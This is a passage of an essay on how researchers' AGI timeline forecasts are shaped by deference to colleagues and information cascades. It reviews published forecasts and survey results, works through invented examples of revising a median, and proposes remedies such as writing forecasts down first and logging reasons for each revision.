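One respondent to Sam Clarke's survey, whose "inside view" owed a lot to the people around them, said they had absorbed Cotra's forecast of 2040 to 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years. They would have given both forecasts less weight if they had been seeing them and their methods for the first time.

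The respondent described going through the process that Clarke had worried about. It didn't clearly shorten their timeline, though, because the two forecasts they had absorbed were decades apart.

When Greenblatt takes other people's views into account, his median forecast becomes later and his distribution a bit wider, but his probability of very short timelines rises. In March 2026 he commented on an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, who had argued that people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates. Greenblatt gave about a 25 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. He explained in a footnote that he usually states something close to his independent impression, to avoid what he calls deference cascades.

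It may seem odd that deference can do both. In this invented example, a forecaster gives her own view a weight of 70 per cent, a group of sceptics 20 per cent, and a group with very short timelines 10 per cent:

| | Her own view | Sceptics | Very short timelines | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within one year | 5% | 0% | 25% | 6% |
| Chance within five years | 50% | 8% | 80% | 44.6% |

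Listening to both groups raises the probability she gives to AI within a year and pushes her median past five years. The effect of deference on a timeline depends on whom the forecaster defers to, and Greenblatt evidently has in mind people with shorter timelines than his as well as people with longer ones. Someone who defers only to colleagues in one laboratory would not get this spread.

He added that he can't fully separate his independent impression from deference to others, because his views come from talking to a wide range of people. He is careful about this distinction, so most forecasters probably can't draw it exactly either.

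Another forecaster gives some probabilities in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* but would rather not publish any, because they seem to feed information cascades and hide the models behind them. His concern is reasonable, but if forecasters kept their numbers private, nobody could trace how their views change, and people would probably guess the numbers anyway.

### Social pressure in both directions

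Cotra's comment in early 2025 also explained why she deferred to engineers at research organisations rather than to employees of AI companies. She wrote that company staff had the most hands-on experience but didn't seem to think as rigorously about the theoretical arguments. Some had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025, "as you might expect from their incentives and social climate". This was an outsider's account of their motives, and she didn't compare them with people in similar jobs elsewhere.

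The replies addressed her point about experience but not the one about social climate. One researcher doubted that most company employees had much experience with AI agents, since they work on other things, and thought he had more himself. He made an exception for a minority who worked on agents with unreleased models, who he thought were ahead of everyone else. If he is right, Nadia should care a good deal about which colleagues she is hearing from, because a colleague with a short timeline may have no better evidence than she had at her university.

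Kokotajlo gave a median of 2027 in 2023, while he was at OpenAI. He left in 2024, and his median was still 2027 in early 2025, so leaving a company that was trying to build AGI didn't quickly lengthen his timeline. This is only a small test of the company's influence, because he already expected AGI soon when he joined, and after leaving he worked with other people who took short timelines seriously.

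Long timelines can have social causes too. In an earlier discussion of Cotra's Bio Anchors report, which gave a median of about 2050, Kokotajlo argued that information cascades were one of the main reasons people's timelines were so long. He thought timelines in his community would be shorter on average without them. As weak evidence, he cited a poll he had run asking readers for both their inside views and their all-things-considered views.

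Cotra's account doesn't fit very well with the idea that social pressure kept forecasts at Open Philanthropy long. In 2023 she listed people who had been more right than she had in 2020, including Holden Karnofsky, who helped found and lead Open Philanthropy. Her timeline had since shortened partly because of her colleague Tom Davidson's model of how AI could speed up AI research. So at least some influence from senior colleagues pulled towards shorter timelines. But Cotra was a prominent researcher with a published forecast, and pressure may have worked differently on people with less standing. Open Philanthropy funded much of the work on AI safety, so a junior employee or a grant applicant could have had reason to keep quiet about a median forecast of 2030.

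Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the report's fiercest critics, has said that he didn't know when AGI would come, and that he called Cotra's timelines too long only because she could fairly ask in which direction she was wrong. Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had strongly attacked medians of 2050 but had hardly ever criticised very short timelines, so readers could reasonably infer that he expected dangerous AI around 2028 to 2030. A respected member of a group can influence its timelines in this way without stating their own, because others learn which dates will get them criticised.

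Yudkowsky disliked the title *AI 2027*, which he thought would damage its creators' credibility when 2027 came. He said nothing before the launch because he didn't expect an objection to have any effect. Kokotajlo replied that he was fairly confident the group would have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had complained. A group that is willing to listen can still miss an objection if the person who holds it assumes that raising it is pointless.

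### Whether forecasters know why they moved

People are often wrong about the causes of their own judgements. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. A forecaster who shortens her timeline after a year among colleagues with shorter ones might likewise sincerely believe that a benchmark result changed her mind.

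This is a greater problem for some of these accounts than for others. Erdil wrote down his revenue forecast, and Greenblatt his prediction about software tasks, before events contradicted them, so neither man could have invented the surprise afterwards. Cotra cites no such record in her comment of how fast she had expected AI to master her benchmarks, and people can remember a surprise as bigger than it was. Her admission that she was deferring to her social circle is more believable, because forecasters usually get more credit for thinking independently. But even a real surprise doesn't determine how much a forecaster should revise. Erdil took ten years off his timeline after seeing revenue grow several times as fast as he had expected, and someone with different friends might have taken off five or twenty.

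Forecasters who publish accounts of their own revisions are unusual in that most of them think about timelines for a living, expect strangers to check their reasoning, and know about herding and information cascades. They may resist colleagues' influence better than an ordinary researcher does, or they may just be better at finding technical reasons for a change that had other causes.

Greenblatt, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland are four of the best-documented forecasters in this field, but they read and discuss one another's work, so their histories provide less evidence than four independent cases would. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt thanks eight people for comments or discussion, including the other three. Contact with the industry and with Kokotajlo didn't make him accept Anthropic's date, to which he gave a probability of about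 6 per cent.

These accounts are most likely to miss employees who gradually absorb their colleagues' shorter timelines. An employee's forecast might move from 2045 to 2033 over two years of lunch conversations without the employee publishing either date.

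## How far to trust a timeline formed among colleagues

Suppose that when Nadia joined the laboratory, she expected AGI in 2045, with an 80 per cent range from 2031 to 2095. Two years later, her median has moved to 2033 and her range has shrunk to 2029 to 2035. If AGI arrives in 2036, her new median will be off by three years instead of nine, but her new range will miss the date that her old one included. A policymaker who has already talked to five of her colleagues will also learn less from her than before.

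Someone deciding how far to trust Nadia's forecast therefore needs to know whether it is accurate, whether its stated uncertainty is right, and whether it adds anything to what other people have said. Contact with colleagues can make it more accurate but worse in the other two respects.

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI, but many forecasts of AI progress up to 2025 can now be checked against what happened. They are direct evidence of how well people forecast AI progress, although none comes from a study that measured how much colleagues had influenced the forecasters.

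### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave this result a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups also underestimated progress on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

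The last column of this table shows what superforecasters would have said if they had given the experts' forecast a weight of 0.27, the average in Yaniv's first experiment:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters after moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 12.6% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 12.0% |
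| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 26.4% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 13.7% |

Moving toward the experts' forecasts would have helped the superforecasters on every question, but not by much, because the results surprised the experts too. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four results depended heavily on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the experts deserve much less credit than that.

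Experts' enthusiasm for their own field didn't help them forecast climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. A superforecaster who moved towards the experts' forecast would have been less accurate. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the tournament doesn't support a general rule of trusting whoever works closest to a technology.

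Nor did the tournament's AI experts have especially short timelines. The 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey about progress in 2025 had more in common with Nadia's colleagues. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and most of those who had worked or studied in AI had done so for five years or less. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

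| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Would a much higher forecast have been closer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 | No |
| Fixing problems in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% | No |
| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% | Yes |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% | Yes |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% | No |
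| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Yes |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | No |

Respondents who expected such machines before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest. Moving towards their forecasts would have improved accuracy on Cybench and OSWorld but reduced it on SWE-bench Verified. On the other two benchmarks, the median forecast was so close to the actual score that any large move would have overshot. Overall, people with timelines of 2030 or earlier were slightly less accurate than people with longer ones, but the difference was not significant.

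Whether short-timeline colleagues would have improved a forecast depended on the forecaster's starting view. A superforecaster in 2022 underestimated AI progress and would have gained from listening to almost anyone more optimistic. Someone who already held the survey's median view in early 2025 had little to gain when forecasting benchmarks.

The scenario *AI 2027* made a more ambitious set of predictions. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Progress predicted to take about eight months had taken a year. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of those were about computing power, so the group preferred to average across categories.

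The categories differed widely. The newsletter Second Thoughts points out that the group's own estimate put AI's speed-up of AI research at only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied in a comment that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The AI Futures Project explains that its starting estimate of the speed-up was too high because it published the scenario before a METR trial found that AI tools had slowed programmers down.

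The verdict changed in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues used METR's new report on Anthropic to estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. That put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. A newcomer who had adopted the scenario's dates in 2025 would have looked too hasty in January 2026 and too cautious in November. The scenario was also faster than its main authors' median forecasts, so the 65 per cent figure applies to the published scenario rather than to what they believed.

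Some people with short timelines were wrong, including AI company employees who, as Cotra recalled, had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025. She gave no names or numbers, so it is unclear how common such predictions were or how confident the employees had been. But a newcomer who adopted their dates in 2020 would have been wrong too.

Adopting a date is different from moving towards it, though. Suppose that in 2020 a researcher's median forecast for AGI was 2050, her colleagues said 2025, and she moved halfway, to about 2037. Her new forecast will turn out closer than her original one only if AGI arrives before late 2043. Her colleagues were wrong about 2025, but we don't yet know whether they moved her in the right direction.

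### Why good short-range forecasts don't settle the date

The disagreement between Lifland and Erdil suggests that people can expect the same benchmark scores but put AGI decades apart, so the survey's accurate forecast for FrontierMath is no reason to prefer an early date or a late one.

The tasks in benchmarks are also tidier than most work. RE-Bench was designed to track how well AI can do AI research, but Epoch AI points out that its tasks come with clear feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, while a real research project can involve millions of lines of code. In Redwood Research's post on software tasks, Greenblatt estimates that AI can handle tasks only a half or a third as long when they are picked at random from the work inside AI companies as when they come from METR's tests. He doesn't think that gap is growing quickly. Naam thinks it is, because the length of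 task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

If Greenblatt is right that the gap stays at a factor of three, and task lengths double every four months, any given level of ability arrives only about six months later. If Naam is right, the delay keeps growing. Both men could forecast METR's next measurement correctly without settling this dispute.

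Revenue is harder to dismiss as artificial, since companies pay for AI they expect to be useful. The survey's respondents were probably among the people most optimistic about AI, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half. This counts against the view that AI does well in tests but disappoints at work. Still, revenue could be high even if AI helps with many tasks but can't take over a whole job.

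In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risks. That result concerns risk rather than dates, and it may change when more questions resolve in 2030. For now, a colleague's good record of forecasting benchmarks is a much weaker reason to trust her about AGI than about benchmarks. Cotra came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, and at about the same time she wrote that she deferred heavily to others on timelines.

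### Ranges that were too narrow

We can sometimes tell that forecasters are overconfident before anyone knows the answer. In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, most of them as ranges that readers were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) describes a question about what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened.

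Suppose five people say 50 to 80 per cent and five say 85 to 99. At most five of the ten ranges can contain the result, but if the forecasters judged their uncertainty correctly, about nine in ten of their ranges should contain the answer over many questions. Carlini found overconfidence on all his questions, and he believes it affects people who expect AGI soon as well as people who think language models will never be useful. His readers volunteered, so they may not be typical, and the method can't identify which of them were overconfident.

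Now suppose the ten people work together and have all settled on 85 to 99 per cent. All ten could be right, so Carlini's method would no longer reveal overconfidence, even if they had converged by copying one careless colleague.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how suddenly a confident group can be surprised. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt "somewhat more confident" because their models and evidence had improved. METR's report came less than three months later. Even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold that November.

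One surprise of this size doesn't prove overconfidence, because events with a 4 per cent chance happen one time in 25. METR's estimate is also very uncertain, and the real speed-up may be smaller. But the group's members share a model, so a fault in it would make all their ranges too narrow.

A longer record would help if it included probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A hit rate of 48 per cent would be excellent if the predictions were made with 50 per cent confidence, but terrible if they were made with 90 per cent. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) avoids this problem by attaching probabilities to its ten predictions. In each of five categories, it gives AI about an 80 per cent chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20 per cent chance of managing a harder one.

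Even that many tasks would show little. If AI has an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier tasks, and the tasks are independent, it has about a one in three chance of managing all five (0.8 to the fifth power). A perfect score on those five therefore wouldn't show that the author had been too cautious. The tasks also aren't independent, because one unexpectedly good model could manage several of them.

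### What might make forecasts more reliable

The best-supported remedy is to write down a forecast before discussing it. On Estimize, the group's average was usually more accurate when users couldn't see one another's forecasts, although seeing them tended to help each individual. A newcomer can keep both benefits if she writes down her forecast and saves it, then makes a revised one after listening to her colleagues.

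Writing may also be more useful than talking. After the 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo and others repeatedly ran an exercise in which people set out how they expected AI to develop. Kokotajlo reported in the comments under Habryka's post that participants got more from having to write out their median scenario than from the discussion, so later versions consisted mostly of writing. Greenblatt wasn't sure how much the exercise had changed anyone's mind, and nobody seems to have checked whether it made forecasts more accurate. One clear benefit is that others can grade the claims in a detailed scenario, as the AI Futures Project found with *AI 2027*.

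Only indirect evidence supports reporting an independent impression separately from an all-things-considered forecast. Enke and Zimmermann found that people double count much less when they see original estimates instead of averages, and an all-things-considered forecast is a kind of average. No experiment has tested this remedy with timelines.

Clarke's advice to name one's sources takes almost no effort to follow. *When reporting AI timelines* gives examples of what people might say: that they put their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought, or that they don't know whom to defer to. One of Clarke's readers had spent a year asking people where their timelines came from and had rarely got an answer. Another pointed out that "deferring" can mean adopting someone's forecast or only moving towards it. If someone whose independent impression is 2060 defers to a forecaster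 who says 2040, she might end up at 2040 or at 2050. She should therefore say both whose forecast she used and how much weight she gave it.

Naming the sources behind a forecast is most useful when someone traces them back to the original evidence. For example, many people relied on Cotra's report Bio Anchors in 2022. A later review by Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, explains that the report based its estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a single paper. Algorithmic progress is the improvement in what AI developers can achieve with a given amount of computing power. The paper had measured it on an image-recognition task that was already fairly easy, and Cotra used a rate of about 30 per cent a year. Alexander puts the true rate at 200 per cent.

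Over five years, growth of 30 per cent a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, and growth of 200 per cent multiplies it by 243. Everyone who took their date from the report inherited this error, which made their timelines longer. Cotra had said that she was least sure of this part, but a warning like that easily gets lost when people pass on only the date. Anyone who traced the forecast to its source would have seen how much depended on one paper, but only later research showed that the number was wrong.

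Seeking out people who disagree has better support, at least for forecasts in general. The median forecast in the 2022 tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But both groups underestimated AI, so combining their forecasts couldn't correct that error. A useful dissenter should make different mistakes from Nadia's colleagues and have made predictions that others can score. Nadia can also compare her forecast with a simple trend line. Individual forecasters in the tournament were no more accurate than such a line, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

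Colleagues can agree on some things and still make useful forecasts. Clarke accepts that it can be good for different groups to base serious work on different assumptions about timelines. A laboratory can plan for AGI in 2029 without expecting every employee to believe that date.

The last remedy is to record the reason for each revision. Kokotajlo and colleagues did so in April 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They cited a new version of METR's measurements, results from three new models, and a shorter estimated doubling time for task lengths. The fourth reason was a judgement by Kokotajlo, who was impressed by one of the new models and decided that an automated coder would need to complete one-year tasks, rather than three-year tasks, 80 per cent of the time.

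Going from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings. At a steady four months per doubling, that is about six months, or roughly a third of the revision. The true share is probably smaller, because the group's model allows doublings to speed up. A reader who accepts the data but rejects the judgement can still estimate how much of the revision to keep.

### A worked revision log

Marta, another invented researcher, joins an AI laboratory in January 2026 with a median of 2042 for AGI. By November her median is 2034. Her colleague Jonas expects AGI in 2030.

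| 2026 | Reason for the revision | Type | Change | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | AI completes longer software tasks than she had predicted in writing | New public data | 2 years earlier | 2040 |
| April | Jonas explains why a shortage of training data is unlikely to slow AI, and she checks his reasoning | New argument | 2 years earlier | 2038 |
| May | She learns that Jonas expects AGI in 2030 | Opinion | 2 years earlier | 2036 |
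| July | An unreleased model does work that she had thought was a year away | New private data | 1 year earlier | 2035 |
| September | A trial finds that AI tools help researchers less than they think | New public data | 1 year later | 2036 |
| November | Two more colleagues say 2030 | Opinion | 2 years earlier | 2034 |

New data account for two of the eight years, the argument for two, and colleagues' opinions for four. Without those opinions, Marta would forecast 2038, which is her independent impression.

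A policymaker who already knows that Jonas expects AGI in 2030 should discount both the May and November entries if the two colleagues in November got their date from him. Marta's 2034 is halfway between her own forecast of 2038 and his 2030. If the policymaker tries to weight Marta and Jonas equally by averaging 2034 with 2030, she gets 2032, and Jonas's opinion has three-quarters of the weight. Averaging 2038 with 2030 gives 2034 and weights their opinions equally.

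Someone who has never heard of Jonas gets his view through Marta's forecast, so they have no reason to remove that view altogether. They should only avoid counting it more than once. When Marta asks her two colleagues where they got 2030 and both name Jonas, she should reverse the November revision herself and go back to 2036.

If the policymaker saw the software results in March and has already shortened her own timeline because of them, she shouldn't shorten it again because Marta did. The same goes for Jonas's argument if she has heard it, although Marta's check gives her a little more reason to think it is sound. The July entry is probably the most informative for her, even though it moved Marta's timeline by only a year, because she couldn't have seen the unreleased model.

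### Whether anyone can separate the reasons

A log like Marta's looks more precise than it is, partly because the number of years assigned to each reason depends on the order in which she met them. Suppose she had heard the 2030 forecast from Jonas and the others on her first day and moved halfway toward it, from 2042 to 2036. The data and the argument would later have moved her own view from 2042 to 2038, and therefore her combined forecast from 2036 to 2034. Her information and her first and last forecasts would be the same, but opinion would account for six of the eight years instead of four.

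Her independent impression is 2038 in both cases, so it is a better figure to pass on than the number of years each colleague shifted her forecast.

Marta can also put an entry under the wrong heading. If she accepted the argument about training data mainly because Jonas made it, the April entry belongs with the opinions, and her independent impression is 2040. If she isn't sure why she accepted it, she could report her impression as 2038 to 2040. Her colleagues may have influenced even the data she recorded, because they were probably more eager to point out the impressive results in March than the disappointing trial in September.

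No study has tested how accurately people sort their reasons like this, and research on how badly people explain their own choices suggests they will make many mistakes. Entries like the one for March are more trustworthy, because Marta had written down a prediction that the result then contradicted. For the rest, the log gives a rough upper and lower limit. That is still better than giving 2034 alone, which a reader might take to be entirely Marta's own work or entirely Jonas's.

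### When discounting goes too far

A reader who learns about herding may start to treat everything from an AI laboratory as one repeated opinion. That can be as serious a mistake as double counting. Suppose the policymaker's own median is 2045, Jonas's errors are typically half the size of hers, and their errors are independent. She should then give his forecast four times the weight of her own, which moves her median to 2033. If she ignores him because everyone at his laboratory says the same thing, she stays at 2045. She should still give weight to Jonas's forecast while discounting the people who repeat it.

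Laboratories also have knowledge that they don't publish. For its November 2026 report, METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed the acceleration to unreleased models. Mowshowitz hadn't expected so many people to be surprised by this. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and people inside the companies had been saying for some time that what they saw pointed to short timelines. Anyone who dismissed those statements as hype or groupthink had ignored useful evidence.

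But the reaction to the report also shows why some discounting is necessary. A listener who heard from five of the forecasters who had revised their timelines would mostly have heard METR's view five times. In a separate post, Mowshowitz worried that some people were now overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that few of them could check the basis for the estimate because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, which it said was proprietary and could help competitors. Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

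Outsiders can partly test claims of inside knowledge by asking laboratory employees to predict results that will soon be public, such as the scores of upcoming models. If the employees' unpublished information is as valuable as they believe, their predictions should be clearly better than those of well-informed outsiders. Success would show that the employees know more about the near future of AI, but it would be much weaker evidence that they know more about AGI.

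Employees may have to refuse to forecast next month's scores, because the forecast could reveal company secrets. They can usually still say how far their timelines moved when they first used an unreleased model. A listener then learns how strong they found the evidence without learning what it was. The listener can also compare that shift with how far the employees' timelines moved after they talked to colleagues.
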